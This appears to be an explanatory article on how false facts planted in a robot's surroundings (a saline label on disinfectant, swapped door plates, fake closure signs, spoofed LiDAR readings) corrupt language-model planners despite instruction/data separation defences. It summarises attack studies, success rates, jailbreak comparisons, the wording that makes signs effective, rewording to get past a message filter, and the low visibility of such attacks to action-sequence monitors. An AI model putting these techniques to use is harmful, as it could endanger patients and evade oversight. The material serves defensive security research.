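# False facts in a robot's surroundings, and why separating instructions from data does not stop them

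## What does separating instructions from scene content block, and what gets through?

An embodied agent is a machine that perceives its surroundings and acts on them physically, such as a warehouse picker, a household arm or a delivery robot. Many recent ones take instructions in ordinary language. A planner, which is a large language model or a vision-language model that also reads images, turns the instruction into a sequence of actions, and conventional robot software carries them out. The planner also needs scene facts, which are statements about the surroundings that the plan depends on. To follow "Bring saline to room 214", for example, it needs to know where the saline is, which door belongs to room 214 and whether the corridor between them is open. The robot gets most scene facts by looking.

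An attacker can mislead a robot through its surroundings in two ways. One is to leave written orders in view of the camera, hoping the planner will treat them as instructions. The other is to leave false information, such as a wrong label, so that the robot carries out a legitimate instruction wrongly. Security researchers have focused mostly on written orders. Their main defense is channel separation, meaning any design in which only designated sources, such as an operator's console, can issue instructions and everything the robot perceives is treated as data.

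### From the camera to the wheels

*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. Perception models process sensor data, a semantic map records what things are and where, and a task-state manager tracks completed steps. Software converts all of this into structured or plain text called the world state, which has four parts: objects and their attributes; spatial and task relations; affordances (the actions an object permits) and rules about the stage of the task; and feedback from earlier actions. At step t, the planner π receives the user's instruction U and the state S_t and produces a plan, A_t = π(U, S_t). An executor translates the plan into motion through a library of skills, motion planners and low-level controllers. The motion changes the world, which determines the next state, S_{t+1}.

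For example, a nurse asks a hospital delivery robot to bring saline from a storeroom to room 214. The robot's camera captures an image of a shelf, and a perception model reads the label on one of the bottles. The robot records in its world state that bottle 3, on the second shelf, contains saline. The planner writes a plan: drive to the storeroom, pick up bottle 3, drive to the door marked 214, set the bottle down. Controllers turn each step into wheel speeds and gripper positions.

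When the planner reads the entry about bottle 3, it may no longer have access to the photograph the entry came from, and the entry looks the same as one a pharmacist typed in by hand. Planners typically treat such entries as trusted facts, as Liu and colleagues point out, even though they are intermediate representations whose correctness depends on every earlier step. Some newer models, including PaLM-E and RT-2, combine vision, language and action in a more unified network. They still depend on what the camera sees, and they may have no written world state to inspect.

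### Prompt injection

The term prompt injection dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C applies it to applications whose developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then use the model's response as if the two were firmly separated. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the application in the CV, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the system directly and only writes something that it will later read.

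A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. Suppose a nurse gives a robot an instruction, and someone has taped a note to the storeroom door ordering the robot to take its load to the loading dock. Without channel separation, the nurse's words and the note reach the planner in one stream, and the planner may follow either. Liu and colleagues review earlier experiments in which instructions delivered through images made robots behave as the attacker chose.

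### How designers separate the channels

One family of defences trains the model to rank its sources. Wallace and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's system instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank whatever tools or documents return. During training the model sees many conflicts between sources and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. The original scheme had three levels, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to five. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data have a similar effect, because the responses in them nearly always follow the text in the system role. A robot trained this way ranks the console above the camera, so it follows the console rather than the taped note. But the ranking covers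 only who may give orders, not who is right about the world. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) includes a written trust ranking for software agents that bars any action requested only by a tool output, and leaves contradictions the ranking cannot resolve to the model's own knowledge and judgment. Training may even push the other way. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) speculates that models learn to rely on tool output because, in training, a search result or a script's output is usually more accurate about the world than the user. This applies even more in a storeroom, where the camera ranks lowest for orders but is the best source of facts, since the nurse cannot see the shelf.

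Another family of defenses marks perceived text as data. The simplest versions wrap outside content in tags or special delimiters. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the mark into the model. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and ASIDE applies the same 90-degree rotation to the embedding of every data token. The word "saline" therefore has a different representation in a document than in an instruction, from the first layer onward. The surrounding software assigns the roles according to where the text came from, so text in a document cannot become an instruction by imitating the delimiters. To test separation, the researchers plant an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it carries out the planted instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data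 part. The score does not measure whether the data are true. The rotation also leaves the word on a label readable, as it should, because a robot needs the label to find the saline.

The shielded planner is a more drastic design that hides the scene from the planner until the plan is fixed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples for software agents, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first writes a program to complete the user's task, which ordinary security analysis can then examine. Typically, a second model that cannot call tools reads the untrusted material and returns only values, such as the number of the bottle whose label says saline. This design fixes the control flow (which actions may run and in what order) before any outsider can influence it, but the data flow (which values fill those actions and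 decide between branches) still depends on the scene.

### A strict definition and a perfectly separated robot

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives the most exact statement of the goal, which it calls command-data separation. A system has this separation if a trusted part of it, outside the model, classifies every input as "command" or "data" under three conditions. First, the classification must depend on an authenticated channel or a fixed property of the representation, never on what the content looks like, so that no wording can get an input classified as a command. Second, the system must be able to check the classification before it acts, and attacker-controlled input must not be able to change it. Third, no input classified as data may cause an operation that the system reserves for commands.

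The two researchers argue that no separation a model learns purely from content can meet this definition, since the attacker writes in the same medium from which the model draws its conclusions. Training a model to rank sources therefore falls short, however much it helps in practice. Marking text with roles assigned from outside the model, as in ASIDE, comes closer, but the model must still learn not to follow instructions in text marked as data. In the researchers' own design, Trinity, the planner reads untrusted material freely, unlike the shielded planner, but can only propose actions from a finite list. A simple deterministic checker, with no language model in it, allows or refuses each proposal.

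Now suppose that the hospital robot fully meets the definition. It does not obey the note on the storeroom door, because the note arrived through the camera and the robot treats camera input as data. Someone then puts a saline label on a bottle of disinfectant. The perception model reads the label correctly, and the trusted sorter correctly files the text as data. The world state records that the bottle contains saline, so the planner selects it and the robot delivers disinfectant to room 214. All three conditions hold throughout. The nurse ordered the fetching and delivery, and no data triggered an operation reserved for commands.

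Swapped door plates work similarly. If someone swaps the plates on rooms 214 and 241, the robot carries genuine saline to the wrong patient, and every step of the plan runs as approved. The false entry is a relation (which room a door leads to), whereas the label falsified an attribute of an object.

A fake "corridor closed" sign exploits a different part of the plan. Any sensible delivery plan includes a condition that if the corridor is closed, the robot should take another route, wait, or return and report. The sign determines which branch the robot takes without supplying a destination or an object. This is branch steering, in which an attacker supplies false observations so that an agent takes a harmful branch already in its approved plan. The effect depends on what the designers put into the branches. In the hospital, it might be a late infusion or a detour past a place that suits the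 attacker.

The label, the plates and the sign are claims about a liquid, a door and a corridor, not commands. They matter only because an honest instruction depends on them. Without the nurse's request, they would cause no action, but the note would still contain a request for a trip to the loading dock.

The sign is the hardest of the three to classify. "No entry" is grammatically an order, and the hospital wants its robots to respect genuine closures. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it. If the system's policy tells an assistant to abide by the verdict of an authenticated permission checker, the assistant is following the policy when it does so. A document gains no authority just by claiming to contain an authoritative decision. The hospital could delegate authority to closure signs in the same way, but the robot would then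 need a way to tell the facilities department's sign from one that a visitor printed at home. Sorting inputs into commands and data does not provide one.

The definition's third condition could be read more strictly, so that perceived content may not influence even the choice of bottle or door. The operator would then have to specify the bottle's exact position and the door's coordinates in advance. Industrial arms behind fences can work that way because engineers arrange their surroundings to suit the program, but in a storeroom that staff restock during the day, the bottle may move. A designer cannot block the false label this way without also preventing the errand, because the robot needs to use what it perceives to choose the bottle and the door.

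An attacker whose note has failed can also write a false claim that serves the same purpose. Liu and colleagues start from a fixed adversarial goal and express it as false entries in the world state, in the format the planner expects and with no competing instruction. They alter the planner's input text directly and assume that an upstream fault let the changes in, so they did not test physical labels or signs. They also found that corrupted plans often fail in execution, because the objects they name must exist, be within reach and permit the action. A real bottle with a false label on a real shelf already meets those requirements.

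Separating instructions from scene content stops an attacker from adding errands, so the robot will not go to the loading dock or empty a drug cabinet. The attacker can still change values and branches within the nurse's errand. Limiting the attacker to the approved errand may keep the damage small in many household or warehouse tasks. But the hospital errand already includes placing a liquid at a patient's bedside, so the attacker could harm the patient without adding an errand.

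### The same gap in databases and computer memory

Computer security has separated instructions from data before with great success, and the most familiar case is the database. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type fragments of SQL and change the query. The standard cure is the prepared statement, in which the developer defines all of the SQL first and passes in the visitor's values afterwards. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a reference from a software security non-profit, explains that the database can then always distinguish code from data, whatever the input. If a visitor enters a fragment of SQL as a user name, the database looks for a user with that literal name.

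Separating instructions from data does not stop a false value. If a customer gives someone else's address, the database stores it exactly as typed. The security firm Paragon Initiative Enterprises says that prepared statements "cannot save you from bad data". OWASP also warns that attackers can leave the syntax alone and swap one legal parameter value for another that they have no right to use, and it recommends always validating input, with or without prepared statements. Validation mostly checks form. It can reject an email address with no @ sign, but it cannot find out whether the person who typed the address owns it, or whether a bottle labeled "saline" contains saline.

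David C objects to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because language models have no equivalent of the prepared statement and may never get one. Real robots may therefore fall short of the perfect separation assumed above, and the taped note might get through. The label would get through even if the separation were as strict as a database's.

Computer memory is a closer parallel, because attackers there did adapt. A classic attack writes malicious code into a program's memory and then makes the program run it. Operating systems responded, with help from the processor, by marking regions of memory as writable or executable but never both, so that nothing an outsider writes can run. In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2005) tested whether attackers could succeed without adding their own code. They took real file-transfer, remote-login and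 web servers with known memory bugs, and used the bugs to overwrite ordinary data: configuration settings, the identity of the logged-in user, input the program had already checked, and values it used to make decisions. In one file-transfer server, they changed the stored number that identified the current user. The server kept running its own code in the proper order, but gave an ordinary account the powers of the administrator.

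Each of their attacks did as much damage as hijacking the program would have. Non-executable memory could not stop them, because no injected code ran. The researchers expected attackers to turn to such methods once defences had blocked the easier route. In a survey published twenty years later, *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, Chong (2025) still judges that the threat has not received an adequate response.

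This lesson carries over to robots better than the remedies do. Chen and colleagues relied on bugs that let them write to memory they had no right to touch. Programming languages that check every memory access can remove such bugs, though the checks slow programs somewhat and old code has to be rewritten. But anyone who walks through a hospital can alter its surfaces or put a label on a bottle without breaking into anything. Chen and colleagues also found their attacks harder to build than traditional ones, since each required detailed knowledge of how the target program worked. That obstacle looks lower for someone attacking a robot, which relies on many of the same signs and labels that people read.

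### What the advocates of separation concede

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes one of the strongest cases for separation, and lists provable separation first among the three mechanisms it recommends. It also says that separation alone is unlikely to solve the problem fully, because adversarial data may still corrupt what an agent does, for example through the arguments of its tool calls, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. "Bottle 3" in the robot's plan is such an argument.

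Their other two mechanisms would not catch the mislabeled bottle either. Least-privilege sandboxing would give the robot only the permissions its errand requires, but those include picking up bottles that the world state lists as saline. Information-flow control tags data and tracks where it travels, which gives each scene fact a provenance, or record of where it came from. The group notes that authentication shows origin, not safety or correctness. The false saline entry for the disinfectant has good provenance, because the robot's own camera was working properly and read a real label on the bottle.

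Bhattarai and Vu limit their claim in a similar way. They distinguish authorization security, which prevents actions that the user or the context does not permit, from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted actions. Their architecture does not stop a user who is allowed to send email from sending something harmful.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe attacks on software agents in which the agent still performs the user's task, but with data that the attacker controls. Most of the defences they examined failed because they separate instructions from data, while the attacks exploit a lack of separation within the data, between what the system generated and what an outsider wrote. They recommend enforcing this second separation as well. That is at least conceivable for email, because the mail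 service fills in the sender field, the correspondent writes the body, and software can know which is which. A storeroom shelf has no such fields, and the camera receives the same kind of image whether the pharmacy or a stranger printed the word on the bottle.

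## How does a false fact reach a robot's plan, and how often does it work?

A bottle of disinfectant with a saline label harms the patient in room 214 only if three things go wrong in turn. The robot must read the label and list the bottle in its world state as saline. The planner must write a plan that relies on that entry. The robot must then carry out the plan without dropping the bottle, failing to reach it or giving up on the way. The chance of harm is the product of three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

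P(harm) = P(false entry | false label) × P(wrong plan | false entry) × P(wrong outcome | wrong plan)

Researchers have measured parts of this chain in separate experiments, with different models, tasks and robots, so multiplying their figures together would mean little. It makes more sense to consider each step separately. The best-measured steps come after the robot already holds a false belief.

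### What the attacker changes

Liu and colleagues call their attack on the world state Environment State-Text Injection. The attacker leaves the instruction U, the planner π, the robot's software and the physical surroundings alone and changes only some of the entries, so the planner receives an altered state, S̃_t, in place of S_t:

A_t = π(U, S̃_t)

The robot carries out the plan in its real surroundings, x_t, which the attacker has not touched:

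x_{t+1} = E(x_t, A_t)

Here E stands for how the environment responds to the robot's actions. The false entry doesn't move anything by itself. If the world state lists bottle 3 as saline when it contains disinfectant, the bottle stays on its shelf until the robot picks it up.

Liu and colleagues define the attacker's goal as an action, an object, a destination (if there is one) and a final condition that counts as success. In the hospital example, the attacker wants the robot to place bottle 3 at the bedside in room 214, and the attack succeeds if the disinfectant ends up there. The attacker may change only existing entries that bear on this goal, and the changed entries can mention only objects that are present and actions the robot can perform. If the attacker changes several entries, they must all support the goal without contradicting one another. Some changes are in place from the start,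 while others appear only after a particular event, such as a failed attempt to pick something up.

Liu and colleagues call the types of entry that can hold false information carriers, and they list five.

| Carrier | What it records | Hospital example | What the attacker mainly uses it to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object attributes | What a thing is or contains | A saline label on a bottle of disinfectant | Which object the robot handles |
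| Spatial and task relations | Where things are and what belongs with what | Swapped plates on rooms 214 and 241 | The object or the destination |
| Affordances | What an object or place permits | A fake "corridor closed" sign | The destination |
| Task stage | Which steps are complete and what must come next | A false record that a pharmacist has checked the bottle | The order of actions |
| Execution feedback | Whether earlier actions worked | A false report that the robot failed to grip the right bottle | How the robot recovers |

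Anyone with a printer and some tape can try to falsify an attribute, a relation or an affordance. The robot's own software produces the records of task stage and feedback, so a visitor would probably have to break into that software to falsify them directly.

### From the false entry to the finished task

Liu and colleagues tested the attack in three simulated settings. ProgPrompt writes robot plans for household chores as short programs, VoxPoser guides a robot arm with three-dimensional maps of where it should and should not move, and AI2-THOR provides indoor rooms with objects that an agent can handle. They ran each task normally, then with harmless extra text in the world state, and then with false entries. The harmless text matched the false entries in length and style, so they could separate the effect of false information from the effect of extra text.

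They measured the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker intended, at two points. An attack succeeds in the plan if the planner adopts the attacker's goal, and in execution if that goal has been achieved by the end of the run. For comparison, they also inserted the same goals, written as commands, at the same point in the world state. The table gives the results for three planners: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-Plus.

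| Planner | Setting | Command, success in plan | False entry, success in plan | False entry, success in execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ProgPrompt | 66.2% | 100.0% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | VoxPoser | 86.8% | 97.4% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AI2-THOR | 88.5% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | ProgPrompt | 50.9% | 98.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | VoxPoser | 81.0% | 91.4% | 41.4% |
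| GPT-5.6-luna | AI2-THOR | 6.7% | 47.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | ProgPrompt | 28.9% | 91.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | VoxPoser | 67.7% | 100.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | AI2-THOR | 5.8% | 100.0% | 50.5% |

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, false entries succeeded at the planning stage in an average of 99.1% of trials, compared with 80.5% for commands. At the execution stage, false entries succeeded in an average of 45.8% of trials and commands in 34.6%. False entries also outperformed the other attacks that Liu and colleagues tried, which were adversarial text added to the prompt and several kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

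The AI2-THOR results for the other two planners bear most directly on channel separation. When the attacker's goal came as a command, GPT-5.6-luna adopted it in 6.7% of trials and Qwen-3.6-Plus in 5.8%. When the same goal came as a false entry in the same text, GPT-5.6-luna adopted it in 47.6% of trials and Qwen-3.6-Plus in all of them. The commands and false entries also differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues fitted the false entries to the format of the world state and checked that they agreed with one another, but did neither for the commands. Even so, a planner can evidently ignore most planted commands and still believe planted facts.

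False entries corrupted GPT-5.6-luna's plans 47.6% of the time, the lowest rate for false entries in the study. The robot carried out 72% of those corrupted plans, a larger share than in any other case, but the attack still had the lowest success rate in execution, at 34.3%.

Across the study, the robots carried out between 43% and 72% of the plans that adopted the attacker's goal. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to poor plans and to the physical constraints on any plan, neither of which involves checking whether the false entry is true. A more capable robot would presumably carry out more of the attacker's plans, so these failures are a weak form of protection.

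Two design choices raise the attack success rates. The researchers kept only goals that the robot could achieve in the scene, and they counted only tasks that it had completed without interference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 69% of the normal tasks in AI2-THOR but only 25% in VoxPoser. Its VoxPoser attack rates are consistent with only 38 counted tasks, so one task changes the rate by more than two percentage points. Both choices suit a study of how false beliefs affect a working robot, but they would overstate how often an attacker succeeds against an unreliable one.

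False entries also changed the robot's sequence of actions less than commands did. In ProgPrompt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the researchers scored this change at 4.59 for commands and 3.01 for false entries, even though the false entries succeeded more often. Other attacks tended to add irrelevant or impossible steps. In the sample runs with false entries, a robot told to pick up bread picked up a tomato, and a robot told to put a book in a certain place put a cup there, but the plans otherwise looked sensible. A monitor that watches for strange sequences of actions would have little to detect.

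### What makes a false entry convincing

Liu and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. The full method had a success rate of 100% in the plan and 48.1% in execution. When they stopped matching false information to the right type of entry, success fell to 12.5% in the plan and 6.7% in execution. When they dropped the requirement that the changed entries agree with one another, it fell to 37.5% and 25.0%. Skipping a final check of object names and preconditions made little difference (98.1% and 44.2%), probably because they had already removed unachievable goals.

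An attacker who puts a false label on a bottle gets the right type of entry without extra effort, because the robot's own perception software reads the word and records it as the bottle's contents in the usual format. Making that entry agree with the others is harder. The robot may also have recorded the color of the liquid, the shape of the bottle or the section of the storeroom it stands in, and the attacker would have to make all of these fit. The experiment tested only contradictions among the false entries themselves, so it doesn't show how a planner weighs one false entry against several true ones.

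The researchers also ran a demonstration on a real humanoid robot, which they told to walk a set route once and return to its starting point. It did so when given an accurate description of the room, but with a false description it left the route partway and walked towards a computer. The planner received no input from the robot's camera, and the researchers wrote and altered the description by hand. They present the result as a proof of concept and give no success rate.

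Since the experimenters typed in every false entry, the study covers only the second and third probabilities in the chain. Even if a planner treats false entries as true 99% of the time, the danger can be small or great depending on how readily the robot's perception accepts forged labels. Measuring that takes experiments with signs and cameras.

### Signs in front of a camera

Written labels fooled image-recognition models before anyone used such models to plan a robot's actions. In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that text placed over an image could override what CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, recognized in it (recounted in Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, 2026). Researchers call this a typographic attack. In its original form, it uses a false statement about what the picture shows, much like the saline label, and contains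 no command.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, applied the idea to drones and driving agents. The acronym stands for "Command Hijacking against embodied AI", but some of the signs make factual claims. The attacker can put up a sign and knows the robot's task, but has no access to the model's internals. A language model suggests short phrases, and an automated search then looks for the phrase and colors that work best across a set of images. The researchers tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. Both now have successors.

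The clearest example of a sign that states a false fact comes from an attack on CloudTrack, a system that lets a drone find an object from a description. Software first picks out the cars in view, and then a vision-language model checks which one fits. Burbano and colleagues asked CloudTrack to find a Santa Cruz police patrol car in a scene with an unmarked police cruiser and a black civilian sports car. Without an attack, the model rejected both because neither had identifying markings. When the researchers added the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" to the image of the sports car, the model accepted it as the patrol car because of the writing.

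On images not used in the search, the CloudTrack attack succeeded 91.0% of the time with GPT-4o and 66.5% with InternVL2.5. Without a sign, GPT-4o never made the mistake, and InternVL2.5 made it in 15.0% of trials. The images came from a driving simulator, and none of these tests put a sign on a real car. The task also favored the attacker, because the drone was looking for a vehicle identified largely by what is painted on it. The hospital robot similarly relies largely on labels when it looks for saline among bottles of clear liquid.

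Burbano and colleagues tested a second factual sign in a flight simulator, where a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one clear and the other covered in debris. Without the sign, the drone chose the clear roof every time. When the roof with the debris had the words "Safe to land" on it, the drone flew there in 92% of runs. The model's explanation cited the clear indication of safety on one roof and the lack of one on the other, which looked empty. The false sign changed where the drone flew as well as what it planned, though only in simulation.

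The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance. With GPT-4o and the police-car task, a badly chosen phrase never worked, even with optimized colors. Well-chosen phrases succeeded 86.5% of the time in plain colors and 92.0% in optimized colors. Colors made a bigger difference in the landing task, where optimizing them raised the success rate from 25.5% to 72.8%. A forger who knows what the robot needs to find out may therefore need little technical skill for some tasks and a lot for others.

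Burbano and colleagues also tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle, but these signs gave a command. They parked a second vehicle in its path, so it should have stopped, and added a sign telling it to proceed. Given photographs from the onboard camera, GPT-4o decided to proceed in 87.8% of trials with the sign on the parked vehicle, 92.5% with the sign beside it, and 4.3% without a sign. InternVL2.5 did so in 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4% of trials, respectively.

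GPT-4o's explanation for one of these decisions treated the sign's order as evidence about the road. It identified the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision from moving forward, but took the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward". The explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision. If it does, a rule against obeying signs might not have prevented the decision, because the planner was drawing a conclusion from the sign rather than obeying it.

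Deleting all text from the image would stop both kinds of sign. When Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) presented *CHAI* at a conference, they objected that agents need to read signs such as stop signs, and asked how an agent could tell which signs are legitimate.

Other research on physical signs has mostly tested instructions. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation across ten models, and over 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera. Their attacker does not need to know what the user has asked for. Because the signs carry instructions, these rates give little evidence of how often a model would treat a false label as true.

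### Twenty notes on a sorting table

Samarakoon and colleagues tested both commands and factual claims in one experiment, although they did not set out to compare them. They photographed a table from above, with fruit, vegetables, three colored baskets and a printed note just below the baskets. Each model received a photograph and an instruction, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, and answered with an item, a basket and a list of steps. No robot moved, so the results concern only the plans. They ran ten trials of every combination of three models, three table arrangements, three versions of the instruction and 21 notes (20 test notes and a harmless greeting), for a total of 5,670 trials.

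The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never changed a decision. Samarakoon and colleagues sorted the notes by the weakness each was meant to exploit, such as deference to authority. The table below sorts them by content instead, and gives separate rates only for the notes the researchers discuss individually.

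| What the note does | Number of notes | Reported success in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an order or a prohibition | 9 | 80% on average across the three models for a supposed operator override, and 67% for a plain ban on the correct basket. A supposed system update reached 86% with GPT-4o, 68% with Gemini and 2% with Qwen |
| Suggests or prescribes where items should go | 3 | 0% for one of them |
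| Labels a place, for example as a collection point | 4 | 0% with every model |
| States which basket is correct or what it is for | 3 | 0% for two of them when the instruction named only a destination |
| Reports the state of the equipment | 1 | 89% with GPT-4o, 82% with Gemini and 3% with Qwen |

In the table, orders worked and labels failed 100% of the time, but this result is weak evidence about labels that a robot needs for its task. The label in this experiment was a note lying on the tabletop, not attached to any basket, and the instruction had already named the right basket or given the sorting rule, so the models did not need the note. In the storeroom, the nurse asks for saline without saying which bottle holds it, so the robot has only the label to go on.

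The equipment note reported that the blue basket was disabled. It is the only one of the 20 that plainly states a fact about the scene that could change a sensible plan, and it worked about as well as the strongest orders. In one case, GPT-4o chose the red basket, with the explanation that the robot "cannot perform the requested action". This choice followed the operator's instruction as far as seemed possible given the note, which is how branch steering works. One note is not enough to establish a rate for factual claims in general, and this one was headed as a calibration update, which may have given it more authority than a bare statement would have.

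More detailed instructions from the operator did not reliably protect the robot. Notes meant to rewrite the sorting rule never worked when the operator only named a basket. When the operator stated the whole rule, these notes succeeded in 38.0% of trials with Gemini, 20.0% with GPT-4o and 6.0% with Qwen. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives a false sign something to overwrite.

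The model mentioned the note in its reasoning in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. When attacks failed, Gemini explicitly rejected the note in 29.6% of cases, Qwen in 20.2% and GPT-4o in 11.2%. In the remaining failures, the reasoning did not mention the note. Samarakoon and colleagues therefore attribute most of Qwen's low attack success rate to inattention to text in the scene, and warn that a more conspicuous sign might succeed. Such inattention would also make a robot worse at tasks that require reading, such as fetching labeled bottles.

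Burbano and colleagues think their signs carried over to new images better with GPT-4o than with InternVL2.5 because GPT-4o reads text better. All three models in the sorting experiment now have successors, which may well resist planted orders more often. If they also read signs more accurately, false labels could become more effective. Two recent planners, GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus, ignored most planted orders in AI2-THOR but accepted many more planted facts.

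### Three defences on the same table

Samarakoon and colleagues repeated the experiment with three defences. The simplest was a warning in the prompt to ignore any text instructions in the scene and follow only the operator. It cut the attack's success rate to 6.7% with GPT-4o, 0.3% with Gemini and 0% with Qwen. But GPT-4o still acted on the disabled-basket note in every trial where the operator had spelled out the sorting rule. The note's lack of instructions can explain this only in part, because GPT-4o also obeyed the plain ban on the blue basket, which is an instruction, in every trial under the same conditions.

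The researchers also tried a second query, which asked the model whether the plan followed the operator's instruction. The attacks' success rate fell to 4.1% with GPT-4o, 2.9% with Gemini and 0% with Qwen. With Gemini, the attacks that still worked were mostly the note saying the basket was disabled and a supposed safety rule against using it. The second query included the same photograph, with the note still in it, so it gave the model no new information about the basket. A model that believes the basket is out of order has no reason to object to a plan that avoids it, although the second query could catch a plan that strays from the operator's instruction for no apparent reason.

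The third defence covered all the text in the photograph with a solid color before the model saw it, and stopped every attack in 5,400 trials. It works equally well on orders and factual claims because it removes both. It did not hurt performance in this task, since the baskets differed in color and the models could recognize the fruit by sight. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the same defence could impair robots that have to read shelf markings, packaging or medication labels. In the storeroom, it would cover the genuine saline labels along with the false one, and the robot could not choose a bottle.

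### False distances and blocked messages

A false fact can reach a robot's plan through its sensors, without any writing in the scene. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) fed false distance readings to a simulated wheeled robot. The robot measured distances with LiDAR, which times reflected laser pulses, and used ROS 2, common robotics software whose components exchange messages over shared channels. One program divided the 360 readings into eight sectors and described each as clear or close. Another put this description into the system prompt, alongside the developer's instructions, which models learn to rank highest. The model then chose whether to drive forward, turn left or stop.

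Dorzhiev tested three sets of false readings. A false obstacle in front made the robot turn left, and false obstacles on all sides made it stop. It also stopped when the front was clear but the other seven sectors appeared blocked. Each attack succeeded in all 30 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The runs used settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable, so they provide much less evidence than 30 different situations would. Dorzhiev considers the 100% success rate expected because the robot did not check the readings against any other source.

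In the first two cases, the planner responded sensibly to the information it received. A robot with an obstacle in front of it should turn, and a robot surrounded by obstacles should stop. The third response was wrong even given that information, so improving the planner's judgment would correct only the third failure.

Dorzhiev published false readings on the robot's internal channels rather than deceiving a physical sensor. This requires more access than a sticker attack, and it is possible when the robot's operators have not turned on authentication. He acknowledges that the same access would let an attacker drive the wheels directly, but argues that false readings would be harder to detect because the robot's logs would show it reacting reasonably to obstacles that its sensors had reported.

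Dorzhiev also tested written messages that the robot's camera might read on objects. The main ones were orders, and the results varied widely by model. Two of the five models always ignored an open demand to disregard their earlier instructions but always followed orders disguised with special formatting. He then built a filter to screen messages before they reached the planner and tried to get past it with 19 reworded ones. Some of these made factual claims, such as that someone had moved a package from zone A to zone B. The filter rejected any message that mentioned both zones, so these claims never reached the planner, and the experiment does not show whether it would have treated them as true.

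In an earlier version of the test, which used a simpler filter, messages that gave a business reason for the change, such as a false correction from a supervisor, got through every time. The stricter filter stopped them all, and it also passed all 20 of the harmless commands that Dorzhiev used to check for mistakes. But each of those commands mentioned only one zone. If staff had moved the package and left an honest note about it, the filter would have blocked the note too, and the robot would have gone to the wrong zone.

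## Do defences against prompt injection stop false facts?

Researchers have tested whether these defences stop false facts most directly on software agents, which read email, web pages and code and act by calling other programs. Some experiments have tested the same defences against both planted commands and planted data. A forged record can make a software agent click the wrong button, much as a forged label can make a hospital robot pick up the wrong bottle. But some of the defences rely on information available to a computer but not to a robot, so the results only partly apply to robots.

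### What CaMeL guarantees

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a shielded planner, in 2025. The planner writes a program from the user's request and a list of tools, and a separate reading model fills in the values. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.

A CaMeL-style program for the saline delivery would send the robot to the storeroom, use the reading model to find the bottle with a saline label, and store the result. The robot would then pick up that bottle and drive to room 214, with another route in case the corridor is closed. The taped note cannot add a trip to the loading dock. Security researchers call this guarantee control-flow integrity.

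Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who include two of CaMeL's designers, point out that the split between models does not protect the data flow, because the reading model may still return a false value.

CaMeL also controls data flow by tagging each value with where it came from and who may read it. Policies, which are short programs written in advance, check the tags before a tool runs. A policy can stop an agent from sending a confidential document to an unauthorized address, even if the reading model took that address from a stranger's message. Foerster and colleagues point out that writing policies takes expertise, that no method derives them automatically, and that users differ in what they want to allow. CaMeL also cannot handle tasks whose steps are in the untrusted material. If a nurse told the robot to follow the procedure on a sheet taped to a machine, the planner could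 not write the program without reading the sheet.

A hospital could forbid the robot from bringing a patient any liquid identified only by its camera. That would block disinfectant labelled as saline, but also every genuine bottle of saline that the robot finds by its label. If the policy allowed identification by camera alone, it would let the disinfectant through, because both bottles have the same label.

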